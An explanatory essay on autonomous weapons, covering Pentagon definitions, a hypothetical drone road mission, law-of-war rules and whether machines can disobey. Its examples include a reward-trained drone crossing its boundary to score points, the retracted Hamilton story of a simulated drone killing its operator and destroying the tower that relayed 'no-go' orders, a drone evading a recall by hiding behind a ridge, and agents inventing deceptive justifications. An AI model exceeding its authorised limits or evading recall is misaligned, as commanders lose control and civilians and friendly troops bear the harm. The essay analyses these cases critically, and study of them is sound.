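# How much discretion to give an autonomous weapon, and how to tell discretion from disobedience

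## What a weapon decides when it decides to fire

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Guns that shoot down missiles approaching a warship have had a mode that does this since the 1980s. The definition comes from the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call it the most commonly cited definition, though none is universally accepted. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days of 5 June 2026 and to review it every year, so the 2023 wording quoted in this section may since have changed.

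A weapon "decides" to fire only in the sense that a program compares what its sensors measure with the target profile, a stored description of what the weapon may attack, and a good enough match leads to a shot. The decisions that carry responsibility belong to people, mainly the commander, who sets what the weapon may do and answers for it, and the operator, who runs or supervises it.

### The steps of an engagement

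In an invented example, the road mission, a commander wants to stop enemy military vehicles from using a stretch of public road. She sends six armed drones into an area 4 km by 6 km for 40 minutes. Her staff expect jamming, so the drones and their operator will probably lose contact at some point, which engineers call lost link. She therefore has to settle before launch what the drones may judge for themselves. The grant is everything she permits them to decide, together with the limits on it, such as the edges of the area and the 40 minutes.

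An engagement is one use of force against one target or one specific group of targets. It starts with a search, such as a drone flying along a road and scanning it with a camera. Detection follows when part of the picture stands out from the background, for instance a warm patch moving at 40 km/h. At that point the program has registered only that something is there. Identification is the attempt to work out what it is, whether a lorry or a tank, military or civilian, the enemy's or one's own.

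Selection comes next and is easily confused with identification. A drone may identify a dozen military lorries and select one to attack. It then decides when to fire, since a lorry now passing a farmhouse will be in open country a minute later. After firing, the drone checks whether the lorry has stopped. Attacking again is a new decision because the scene has changed. The crew may have climbed out, and another driver may have pulled over to help.

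Who takes each step depends on the kind of weapon. With a remotely operated weapon, a person who is not on board actively controls the aircraft or vehicle. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but its design lets an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The directive's glossary does not include the term "fully autonomous", which people generally use for an autonomous weapon that nobody is in a position to stop.

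| Step | Remotely operated | Semi-autonomous | Operator-supervised | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Person | Person or weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Detect | Person | Person or weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Identify | Person | Person or weapon | Weapon | Weapon |
| Select | Person | Person | Weapon; operator can override | Weapon |
| Time the shot | Person | Person or weapon | Weapon; operator can override | Weapon |
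| Fire | Person | Person or weapon | Weapon; operator can stop it | Weapon |
| Assess | Person | Person or weapon | Weapon, with the operator watching | Weapon |
| Attack again | Person | Weapon, but only against what a person selected | Weapon; operator can stop it | Weapon |

Real equipment doesn't divide tasks as neatly as the table does. The directive specifies the "select" row and the operator's power to intervene, while the other rows show a typical division of labour. For example, a remotely flown drone may well carry software that helps its pilot spot vehicles, or a missile that homes in by itself.

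A weapon can also change columns during a mission. The operator of the six drones can override them only while the radio link works and there is time to react. Once the jamming starts, the same drones, running the same software, move from the third kind of weapon to the fourth. The label "operator-supervised" describes the control their designers provided for, which may not be the control the operator has in the twentieth minute of this mission.

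### Why the line runs through selection

Under the directive, a weapon can decide when to fire and still be semi-autonomous. The glossary says a semi-autonomous weapon may perform several functions by itself, including finding and identifying potential targets, ranking the selected ones, homing in on them and the "timing of when to fire", as long as an operator keeps control over which targets the weapon attacks.

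The distinction then depends on what counts as selecting a target. An operator can select a single vehicle or a "specific target group", for which the Department of Defense gives as examples a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class does not qualify, and neither does a type, such as one model of tank. If a scout reports eight lorries leaving a depot and the operator assigns that column to the drones, they are still semi-autonomous weapons, even though they may search for the column, follow it and choose when to attack. If the operator instead orders them to stop military vehicles on the road, the order names only a class, and the drones select the targets.

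The road mission needs the second kind of order. A lorry doing 40 km/h covers 6 km in nine minutes. If traffic flows steadily over a 40-minute window, most of the vehicles the drones meet will have entered the area after the drones arrived, so no one could have selected those vehicles individually before the jamming began.

Under the directive, the same missile can count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how it is used. Some homing missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when no one is guiding them any longer. The directive still counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that, when the seeker switches on, only what the operator selected will be in view. If the crew fires the same missile down a road in the hope that it finds a target, it is an autonomous weapon by the logic of the definition. The classification therefore depends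 heavily on the word "intended" in the definition. Mines also go off without anyone choosing the victim, but the directive expressly excludes them.

There is a decent case for drawing the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons at target selection. An operator who picks out one particular lorry has checked at least one fact about the world, which an operator who enters "lorries" has not. But the decisions that remain can matter just as much. Suppose the operator selects a fuel tanker in an empty lay-by and lets the drone choose when to attack, and ten minutes later the tanker is waiting at a crossing beside a bus. The weapon is semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, yet the drone's choice of moment determines who else is close to the explosion. The label is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the weapon's other decisions can do.

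A second difficulty arises when other software chooses the target for the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version of the directive used the term "human operator" and that the 2023 version drops "human". This changes less than it seems to, because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. Software therefore cannot be an operator. If a planning program picks the lorry and sends the target straight to the drone, no operator has selected it, and the drone does not meet the test for a semi-autonomous weapon.

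A person who approves whatever the software proposes is a harder case. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon cue potential targets to its operator, and an operator who accepts every cue after a two-second glance has formally made each selection. To address this gap, *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues for treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right and changing the definition to match. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also complains that nobody agrees on what "autonomous weapons" means, but thinks an update would be enough.

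The practice these definitions describe may be about to change. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text and quoted it in a story that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes today's systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If those actions include attacks, the change would move systems from the semi-autonomous column of the table to the operator-supervised one. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, which can be true only if older automatic defences, such as the guns on warships, do not count as AI.

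### Failure and unintended engagement

The directive defines a "failure" as a real or perceived loss of intended function, or the "inability of the system to perform as intended or designed". Possible causes include coding errors, malfunctions and broken communications, as well as human error, enemy decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". By this definition, a drone that attacks an inflatable decoy lorry has failed even if it is in perfect working order.

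An "unintended engagement" is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. It includes collateral damage, meaning harm to people and things near the target, that exceeds what the law of war, the force's own rules and the commander's intent allow. A failure need not lead to an unintended engagement. For example, a drone whose camera ices over may fly home without hurting anyone. But nearly every unintended engagement can be described as a failure of something, because the listed causes of failure are as broad as human error and unanticipated situations, so calling it one explains little about what happened.

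The Department of Defense does not require zero unintended engagements. Its glossary defines minimising failure as reducing their probability and consequences to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not as seeking the lowest possible risk by "never engaging targets". "Failure" and "unintended engagement" both describe outcomes that differ from what people intended, whether or not the weapon followed its orders, and a drone can hit the wrong lorry while staying within every limit on its authority.

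### How armies give discretion to people

Armies faced a version of the commander's problem long before drones, because subordinates have always lost touch with headquarters. Their best-known answer is mission command, in which the commander states what she wants achieved and how much risk she will accept, and leaves the method to the people on the spot. Hepworth and colleagues trace the idea to the Prussian army's *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics, some 150 years ago. NATO has since adopted it as its overarching command philosophy, though the armies that profess it differ considerably in how they practise it.

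Mission command depends on the commander's intent, which Australian doctrine defines as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state". It guides subordinates when they have no further orders. Suppose a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge, and the commander's intent is to keep enemy tanks from reaching the town behind it. If the tanks appear at a ford 3 km upstream, she has good reason to send part of her force there, even though her orders mention only the bridge. Soldiers call this disciplined initiative. It is disciplined because it serves the commander's purpose and not her own. Australian doctrine treats it as a duty, so she might be at fault if she kept her whole force at the bridge.

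The lieutenant can do this because she and her commander share a good deal that nobody wrote down. The same doctrine calls for mutual trust, based on competence at the task, and a shared understanding of the problem. How far this applies to machines is an open question. Hepworth and colleagues mark several principles of mission command "Yes and No" for machines, because the answer depends on the machine's role beside people. They still expect the human role to move from control towards command as robots become more autonomous. The six drones' commander may want the road closed so that supplies do not reach a front line, but a program that contains only a target profile and a set of boundaries has no information about supplies or front lines.

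Alongside intent, a military sets limits through rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where, how and against whom its members may use force. A rule might require two independent signs that a vehicle is military before anyone fires on it, or forbid firing within 200 m of a hospital. These rules can be stricter than the law of war, since a government may have political reasons for restraint beyond what the law requires.

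In air defence, commanders make the same choice with an order of a word or two, because a missile crew may have only seconds. US and NATO forces use three weapons control orders. Under *weapons hold*, crews may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. Under *weapons tight*, they may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under *weapons free*, they may fire at any target not identified as friendly. The orders differ most in their treatment of unidentified aircraft, which a crew must let pass under weapons tight but may shoot down under weapons free. A commander can therefore widen or narrow a crew's discretion by radio within minutes, without changing the crew or its equipment.

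The same choice applies to the six drones, with civilian vehicles in place of friendly aircraft. Suppose that 30 vehicles use the road during the 40 minutes, and that the software classes eight as military and twelve as civilian but cannot classify the other ten. A rule modelled on weapons tight would let the drones attack eight vehicles, and one modelled on weapons free would let them attack eighteen. A missile crew under weapons free has permission to fire but can still decline because something about the radar track looks odd. A drone will hold back from attacking one of the ten unclassified vehicles only if somebody has already programmed in a reason to, in terms that its sensors can measure.

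## How discretion differs from disobedience

Suppose the commander of the road mission learns that one of her drones destroyed a lorry she wishes it had left alone. The drone may have used the discretion she gave it, made a mistake while using it, or gone beyond it, and each case needs a different fix. She can tell them apart by asking, in order, whether the act was within that discretion, whether she wanted the result, and what caused it.

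The order is practical because it starts with what is easiest to establish. Whether a shot fell inside the area and the time window can be measured. The commander's account of what she wanted is easier to distort afterwards, because few people admit to having wanted something that went badly. The fair comparison is therefore with the intent she stated before launch. The cause can take weeks to establish, and may never be known if the drone burned along with its target.

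But we need a convention for deciding which acts are "inside the grant." A commander may permit attacks on enemy military vehicles, but the drones can apply only the target profile, so her permission has to attach to that. If a removal van matches the profile, attacking it is inside the grant, even though the attack is terrible. Limits on place and time should instead be judged by where and when the drone actually acted. Her own infantry, dug in east of the permitted area, rely on its actual boundary. A shot east of that boundary is therefore outside the area, even if the drone's navigation program computed a position west of it. If these limits were judged by the drone's readings, a broken sensor could bring almost any act inside the grant.

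### Six classes of outcome

A drone finds a lorry towing a field gun towards the front, follows it past a farmhouse and fires in open country. No person chose the target or the moment to fire. This is discretion because the commander had permitted the drone to make those choices and is glad of the result, even if the operator would have waited for a bigger target.

Later a drone attacks an army lorry that is driving away from the front. The lorry has a dozen of the commander's own soldiers in the back, whom the enemy captured that morning. The software correctly classified it as a military lorry, and it was inside the permitted area and time window. The fault is in the commander's grant of discretion, which was too wide. She wanted to stop supplies reaching the front, and she could have limited the drones to vehicles heading that way, since a camera can measure a vehicle's direction.

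The next vehicle is a timber lorry with a long load under a tarpaulin, and the software classes it as a missile launcher. This is misidentification, where the program applies a correct rule to a wrong fact. A better classifier might have saved the driver, and so might requiring a second sign that the vehicle was military. Narrowing the grant to vehicles heading for the front would not have. Decoys also lead to misidentification. If the enemy sets up an inflatable launcher to draw fire and it matches the profile, a weapon that attacks it is still acting within the grant.

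Enemy interference can also cause a weapon to act outside its grant. For example, a transmitter near the road sends false satellite-navigation signals, and a drone destroys a lorry 2 km beyond the eastern edge while its own log records a position well inside. This is a breach through fault or interference, as is firing in the forty-third minute because of a faulty clock.

A breach can also occur when every part is working. Engineers train some software by trial and error, awarding it points for results, which produces a learned system whose behaviour nobody wrote out line by line. Suppose the drones' steering program learned in a simulator that awarded ten points for each lorry stopped and deducted two for crossing the edge of the area. Near the northern edge, a drone follows a military lorry 600 m past the line and fires. It has read its position and identified the lorry correctly. In the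 simulator, crossing the line to stop a lorry earned a net eight points. This is a breach through pursuit of an objective. The Asser Institute's *Can AI independently decide to commit wartime treachery?* warns of a parallel in computer defence. Attackers who act in good faith break off when they see a medical or humanitarian sign, so a program built only to protect its network could start displaying such signs, abusing the protection that the law of war reserves for hospitals and relief workers.

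The last class is failure to fire. Suppose the operator selects a fuel lorry and orders an attack while the link is still up, but the drone keeps circling. The release mechanism may have jammed, or glare may have lowered the match quality below the firing threshold. If the commander set that threshold herself, the drone has followed one of her orders over another, and she is responsible for resolving the conflict.

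| Class | Inside the grant? | Result wanted? | Unintended engagement? | Unsanctioned action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Over-wide grant | Yes | No | Usually | No |
| Misidentification | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Breach through fault or interference | No | Usually not | Usually | Yes |
| Breach through pursuit of an objective | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Failure to fire | No shot to judge | No | No | No |

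An unsanctioned action is a use of force outside the grant, or continuing after receiving an order to stop, whatever the cause. The term partly overlaps with unintended engagement. Attacking the timber lorry is only an unintended engagement, because the drone stayed within every limit. Attacking the lorry 600 m past the northern edge is an unsanctioned action, but it is hard to call it an unintended engagement, because the commander meant the drones to hit enemy military lorries. If the spoofed drone hits a school bus beyond the eastern edge, both terms apply.

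A force that investigates only bad outcomes will therefore overlook the strike on the lorry beyond the northern edge, because nobody will report the loss of an enemy lorry as a bad outcome. But the same steering program will follow the next lorry across that edge, where there may be friendly troops.

A drone can disobey an order only if it has received it. If jamming blocks the operator's order to stop and the drone attacks again, it has not exceeded its limits. The commander may deeply regret that attack, but her regret is about the discretion the drones were given to keep fighting without contact.

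### Whether a machine can disobey

Newspapers would probably call both kinds of breach disobedience, and perhaps the failure to fire as well. Whether they would be right depends on what disobedience requires.

On one view, a machine disobeys only if it understands an order and intends not to follow it. Arnold, Briggs and Scheutz (2022), in *Only Those Who Can Obey Can Disobey*, warn against confusing "simply non-conforming behavior with true disobedience", which they say requires some understanding of the command. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, define disobedience as the intentional violation of a norm, and count a violation as unintentional when the agent did not know there was a norm to consider. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) similarly distinguishes malfunction from deliberate non-compliance. A machine capable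 of the latter has to be "aware" that somebody is asking it to do something, and must not simply react to an input.

The spoofed drone fails all of these tests, so it has not disobeyed, just as a car that runs a red light because its brakes failed has not disobeyed. Looking disobedient is weak evidence of disobedience. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, points out that even a machine with no autonomy can misinterpret an instruction and seem rebellious to an onlooker.

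People who take this view also object to the word "rogue" because an inquiry into a "rogue drone" can overlook the people whose decisions led to the drone's behaviour. In the case of the lorry beyond the northern edge, one person chose to deduct two points for a crossing rather than two hundred, another accepted the simulator's results as proof that the drones would stay in their area, and the commander launched them on that basis.

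The rival view is that a functional sense of "disobey" is enough. In this sense, a system disobeys if it registers an instruction, can comply and acts against the instruction anyway. One can test for this by withholding the instruction and seeing whether the behaviour changes. A drone with a dead receiver flies on whether or not the operator sends a recall. Another drone might drop behind a ridge, out of radio range, as soon as the first part of a recall message arrives, and resume its attacks there, but stay high when nobody sends a recall. Its program has plainly registered the message. A commander has good reason to treat the two drones differently, whether or not either has a will, because a new receiver would fix only the first.

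Tests of software without weapons provide limited evidence on this. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested seven AI models as agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Scientific American reported that the institute counted 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs, and that 17 of the 19 came from one model, Mythos 5. The count shows that capable agents sometimes exceed the limits of a task, but not that they had first registered those limits, which the functional sense requires.

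Slavkovik and colleagues think that telling disobedience from accident requires reasons, but asking the machine for them may not settle the matter. The six drones log only sensor readings and scores. A system that produces fluent language can state reasons, but they may not be sincere. *AI Rebel Agents* (Coman and Aha, 2018) describes agents able to produce narratives that justify a refusal "either sincerely or deceptively", so an eloquent explanation proves little.

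Slavkovik and colleagues sort disobedience into direct violation, justified exception, civil disobedience and trolling, largely by the agent's attitude to being seen and punished. For example, a driverless taxi that speeds and counts on escaping a fine is a direct violator, while one that speeds because its passenger is dying is making a justified exception. It is hard to see what punishment could mean to a drone. They allow for penalties that fall elsewhere, such as a complaint to the manufacturer, but a penalty that works by worrying a manufacturer governs people rather than the drone.

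The functional sense of "disobedience" is good enough for deciding what to repair and whether to ground the rest of the fleet. It doesn't justify blaming the machine, because the stricter view is right that blame requires more than any present weapon has. "Unsanctioned action" is the safer term in an incident report because it doesn't imply that the machine has a will.

### Colonel Hamilton's drone

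The best-known story of a disobedient weapon describes something that never happened. In 2023 Colonel Tucker "Cinco" Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone assigned to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. An operator gave the final go or no-go. In Hamilton's story, the drone "got its points by killing that threat", as Verdict quoted him, and the operator's refusals left it with fewer points, so it killed the operator. After the trainers taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower he used to send refusals.

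The society published a summary, and extracts spread widely on social media. An Air Force spokesperson then denied that the service had run any such simulation. Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023) reported the denial and Hamilton's correction. Hamilton told the society that he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment. "We've never run that experiment," he added, "nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the events happened. The thought experiment apparently came from outside the military, but the fact-checkers could not find out where.

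The story is a useful illustration of a breach through pursuit of an objective, though it provides no evidence about drones. It is useful partly because of a gap in the plot. If the drone needs a "go" before it can fire, killing the operator or destroying the tower gains it nothing, because either act would stop the "go" from arriving. The plot works only if silence counts as permission and the scoring awards points for a missile site destroyed against orders. The people who built the system would have decided both. The story therefore supports the functional view, since the imagined drone responds to the "no-go" by attacking its source, but it also supports those who say that talk of rogue machines hides human fault.

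### What carries over from soldiers

Like the lieutenant at the bridge, good soldiers may depart from an order if doing so serves its intent, and they must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, such as one to shoot prisoners. In an interview for Scientific American's *Getting Robots to Say No*, the roboticist Gordon Briggs accepted the comparison between such soldiers and robots that decline commands.

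*The AI Rebellion* (Aha and Coman, 2017), written at the US Naval Research Laboratory, makes the most direct case for giving machines similar latitude. It proposes "rebel agents" that normally cooperate but can object to or reject goals people assign to them, including goals set by commanders and operators. Their rebellion can range from reluctance and protest to outright refusal. Some of the proposed grounds, notably ethics and safety, suit a weapon better than others, such as objecting to a task because it makes poor use of the agent's strengths, which a commander would not want from a drone.

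Aha and Coman trace most rebellions to a difference in information between the agent and the person it refuses. In the twentieth minute of the road mission, for example, with the link gone, a drone's camera may show a bus stopped behind the lorry it is about to attack, and nobody at headquarters can see the bus. But headquarters has information that the drone lacks, such as the position of a friendly patrol beyond the northern edge. The difference in information is therefore a good argument for letting the drone wait or ask, but a much weaker one for letting it do something that nobody authorised.

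Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, built a working example of refusal. Their robot accepts a command only if it meets five conditions: it has a method for the task, it is physically able to carry it out, it can do so now, the speaker's role obliges it to comply, and the act breaks no principle. Their central rule covers the last two:

obl(α, φ) ∧ ¬per(α, ¬φ) ⇒ goal(α, φ)

Here α is the robot and φ is what somebody has told it to do. The robot adopts φ as a goal if it is obliged to do φ and is not permitted to leave φ undone. A second rule permits it to leave φ undone whenever φ is unsafe, meaning that φ might harm any agent.

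In the demonstration, a person tells a small humanoid robot standing at the edge of a raised surface to walk forward. Its sonar detects nothing to stand on, so it refuses and gives that as the reason. The person repeats the command, and the robot replies that walking forward is unsafe. The person then promises to catch it, and the robot obeys the next command. Briggs and Scheutz describe this as a proof of concept, and they wrote the robot's explanations partly by hand.

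The design has two problems when applied to a weapon. First, almost every shot at an occupied lorry might harm somebody, so a drone running the second rule would be allowed to ignore almost every order to fire on one. Second, the program can check whether the speaker has authority over it, but not whether the speaker will keep the promise to catch it. In a separate demonstration, the robot turned down a command from someone without the right role. But an enemy who broke into the radio link could send a drone the equivalent of "I will catch you", such as a message that the bus behind the lorry is empty.

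A weapon needs a narrower test, one of unlawful harm. Around 2009 Ronald Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech designed an "ethical governor" to apply such a test. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes it as a separate module that restricts any use of lethal force to what the law of war, the rules of engagement and proportionality allow. Proportionality requires that expected harm to civilians not be excessive compared with the military gain. An objection in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is that the module still depends on correct classification, which is hard even for people where fighters wear no uniform. The objection is right about checks that use the classifier's label. If the classifier has labelled the timber lorry a missile launcher, a governor that relies on the label will allow the shot. But it could still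 block the shot past the northern edge, because that check needs only a position.

A governor that refuses to fire at a marked hospital is obeying a standing order over a present one, because it compares the scene with prohibitions that people wrote earlier. This differs from a soldier's refusal to shoot prisoners, in which she recognises a wrong that her orders may never have mentioned. The governor's refusal can still be valuable. A commander who wants to commit a massacre with troops needs many people to go along with it, and any of them may refuse. Obedient drones remove that obstacle. A prohibition that the commander on the spot cannot switch off would restore part of it, at least for crimes that sensors can detect.

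### Holding fire but never exceeding orders

Mirsky would let some machines go further. Her model is the guide dog, whose trainers teach it to refuse a command to step into traffic. In her five steps, a machine holds a standing goal such as the handler's safety, interprets the immediate command, infers the plan behind it, checks whether the plan conflicts with its goals, and resolves any conflict by proposing an alternative, asking, or overriding the command. She suggests that at high levels of autonomy, intelligent disobedience can mean breaking the machine's own constraints. Her examples are a warehouse robot that breaks through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire and a driverless car that exceeds the speed limit because its passenger is having a medical crisis.

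For the road mission, the equivalent would be a drone that leaves its area to destroy a rocket launcher 1 km beyond the edge, aimed at a town. Most people would praise a lieutenant who did that. Slavkovik and colleagues give a general reason to allow such exceptions, which is that people can write constraints that fit every situation exactly only for small, controlled environments. A wartime road is hardly a controlled environment, even if the drone's area has a marked boundary.

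Still, the case for letting a weapon fire outside its limits is weak. The lieutenant's move to the ford was justified by knowledge of the commander's purpose, and the drone has no information about that purpose. Other people also plan around the boundary. A patrol may be closing in on that launcher, or headquarters may have told villagers that the ground beyond the edge is safe. An enemy who learned of the exception could place a dummy launcher where a strike would most harm the drone's own side. And since all six drones run the same software, they may all make the same bad exception within minutes of each other.

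An observer also cannot distinguish a justified exception from a breach committed to achieve an objective, because in both cases a functioning drone fires in violation of a limit it had registered. If commanders permit justified exceptions, they lose the clearest sign that something has gone wrong with the software.

A weapon may therefore hold fire more than its orders require, but it may never fire more than they allow. Briggs and Scheutz's rule is similar, since an unsafe command permits the robot only to refrain from acting. The Department of Defense's directive requires some of this restraint. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other constraints its commander and operator intended, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The directive does not give weapons a general power to decline orders.

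The rule is attractive because the shots it prevents can't be undone, while a drone that lets a lorry pass may find it again in ten minutes. To the extent that the limits hold, the commander can also work out the worst case before launch, because everything the drones might hit lies within the authority they were granted.

Holding fire can also get people killed. If haze leads the drones to spare three military lorries carrying 100 artillery shells each, the guns at the front receive 300 more shells, and some may land on people who had no part in the decision. The loss is faster and more certain with a warship's defensive gun, which may not get another chance to fire if it waits a few seconds over a doubtful radar track. And if the drones hold fire whenever a bus is near, enemy lorry drivers will soon learn to travel behind buses.

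This objection counts against a broad permission to hold fire, but not against the ban on exceeding orders. A commander who fears that her drones will hold fire too often can widen the area, lower the threshold for a match or permit fire at unclassified vehicles, subject to the law. She makes those choices before launch and is responsible for them. If she keeps the ban, her drones can't attack the launcher nobody foresaw, 1 km outside the area, and people in the town may suffer as a result. The ban still seems better than a weapon that can exceed its limits whenever its software scores the case as important enough.

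The permission to hold fire also needs limits. The commander can list the grounds for holding fire, such as a bus within the blast radius or a poor match with the profile, and can leave the list almost empty for a ship's gun. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* also calls for a chain of command through which the person giving the order can override the machine's objection. Jamming removes that safeguard in the part of the road mission where the drones are most likely to need it, so for those minutes the list has to be enough without it. Holding fire can also cause physical harm. A drone that breaks off in the last second of a dive still has to come down somewhere, and the planners have to choose where.

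If a drone holds fire for one of the reasons listed in its grant of discretion, it is acting within that grant, and the commander should accept the missed chance to hit the lorry as a result of her own order. Holding fire for no recorded reason is a failure to fire, even if it later turns out that a bus was behind the lorry.

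## What law and policy allow a commander to delegate

A commander can't authorize a weapon to do anything the law of war forbids her to do herself. Her government's policy sets further limits, and for autonomous weapons it can require approval from officials far above her.

### The rules for any attack

The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it accepts most of the core rules as binding customary law. The treaty doesn't mention autonomy, but its rules apply to a drone that picks its own targets just as they apply to a rifle.

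The rule of distinction allows a force to attack only enemy fighters, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A target profile can capture only part of this rule. An army lorry is military by nature, and a camera may well recognise one. A baker's van full of artillery shells is a military objective because of its use, but a camera overhead cannot see the shells. The law protects an army ambulance, even though it may have the same chassis and green paint as the supply lorries. A profile that covers all "military vehicles" includes the ambulance unless somebody adds an exception for the red cross on its roof.

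The law also protects soldiers who surrender or whose wounds have put them out of action. That matters most when a drone is about to attack a stopped lorry again, because the crew may be standing beside it with their hands up. A commander whose drones can't recognise a surrender has a good reason to withhold permission for a second attack.

Additional Protocol I requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. In 2023 the Pentagon added a similar presumption to its law of war manual, covering objects as well as people. These presumptions rule out the widest order the commander might consider for the road mission, which would let the drones attack the ten vehicles the software could not classify as well as the eight it classed as military. Missile crews can sometimes lawfully fire at unidentified aircraft because the authorities have already diverted airliners, so any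 aircraft still in that airspace is probably hostile. The commander has no such information about vehicles on an open public road. She could try to close the road first, but civilians who drove around the roadblock would keep their civilian status.

Proportionality, the rule against excessive civilian harm, depends on what the commander could reasonably expect beforehand. Suppose her staff expect eight strikes, and at night one strike in twenty would catch a civilian car with two people in it within range of the blast. On average, 8 × 1/20 × 2 = 0.8 civilians would be exposed. On market day the share might be one strike in four, which gives 4 civilians for the same military gain. The law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths destroying a lorry can justify, and an average also hides the single strike that lands next to a bus with forty passengers. A drone can count the vehicles near a target,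 but its program has no data on how badly the enemy's guns need a load of shells, which it would need to weigh that load against the people in those vehicles.

The rule of precautions requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians if circumstances permit. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. This last duty is hard to carry out on the road mission, because once the jamming starts, the commander can't find out about the bus behind the lorry, which is visible only to the drone's camera. Before launch, she can have her staff program the drones to break off in situations she can foresee. If the situations she can't foresee are too likely or too grave, she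 shouldn't send the drones out of contact.

### Which judgements need a person, and when

Governments broadly agree that the rules of the law of war bind people. The Pentagon's manual treats them as obligations on persons, not weapons. In 2019, countries in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines. The commander using a drone, rather than the drone itself, therefore has to comply with proportionality.

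They disagree more about how early she may make her judgement. Under the American position, she may make it when she authorises the mission, as long as she knows enough about the drones and the road to expect a lawful result. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants the user to make a judgement about a specific attack in foreseeable circumstances. Human Rights Watch asks for "meaningful human control". It prefers "control" to "judgment" because "control" covers the physical act needed to prevent harm as well as the thinking behind it.

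Much of this depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole road mission is a single attack, one judgement before launch can cover all eight strikes. But if each strike is a separate attack, someone has to judge each one, which nobody can do during the jamming. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which fits either reading.

The single-attack reading is defensible for 40 minutes over 24 square kilometres, because her staff can make a decent estimate of the traffic. It would be much harder to defend for a week, because they can't predict which civilians will be on the roads several days after the mission is approved. Limits on time and area therefore have a legal purpose as well as a tactical one, since they keep the drones from acting on an outdated judgement.

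### What the Pentagon's directive asks of a commander

The central requirement of the U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, in its 2023 version, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Nobody has to approve each shot, so a carefully prepared grant of discretion may be enough. People who authorise or operate such weapons must also follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

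Human Rights Watch objects that the directive doesn't make clear what an "appropriate level" is or who determines it. The objection is reasonable, because one staff officer could think a person should confirm every lorry, another could accept a signature before launch, and both could cite the same sentence in the directive.

One argument for flexible wording is that weapons vary. A ship's crew may have ten seconds to stop a missile, and requiring a person to confirm every shot could lead to the loss of the ship. The same rule might be workable for a drone that can circle above a lorry while its operator looks. American diplomats have argued in Geneva that the right level of human judgment varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon. At a briefing in January 2023, an unnamed Pentagon official defended the use of "judgment" rather than "control". According to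 Human Rights Watch, the official said that "control" had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment, and that removing it was "cleaner".

That complaint about "control" is fair, but it also applies to "appropriate". A flexible standard can work if somebody decides what it means for each weapon and somebody else can check that decision. The Pentagon has a procedure for making the decision, but outsiders can check very little.

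Under a more concrete duty, the weapon must finish an engagement within the intended time and area, or else stop or ask the operator. The 2012 version covered only time, and Human Rights Watch called the addition of area and other operating conditions a positive development. A jammed drone can't ask, so it has to stop. The duty also depends on what the commander and operator intended, so it barely limits the weapon if the commander never states an area. The directive requires "sufficient confidence" that weapons will behave this way, which Human Rights Watch rightly considers weaker than the "ensure" of 2012, though it may be closer to what engineers can honestly promise.

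### Who has to approve the weapon

Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before they go to the troops. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree to development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also agree to fielding. Several uses are exempt from this senior review.

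| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at a lorry that an operator selected | No | Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode |
| Warship's gun stopping a salvo of missiles, with an operator able to intervene | No | Supervised defence of a crewed ship against objects |
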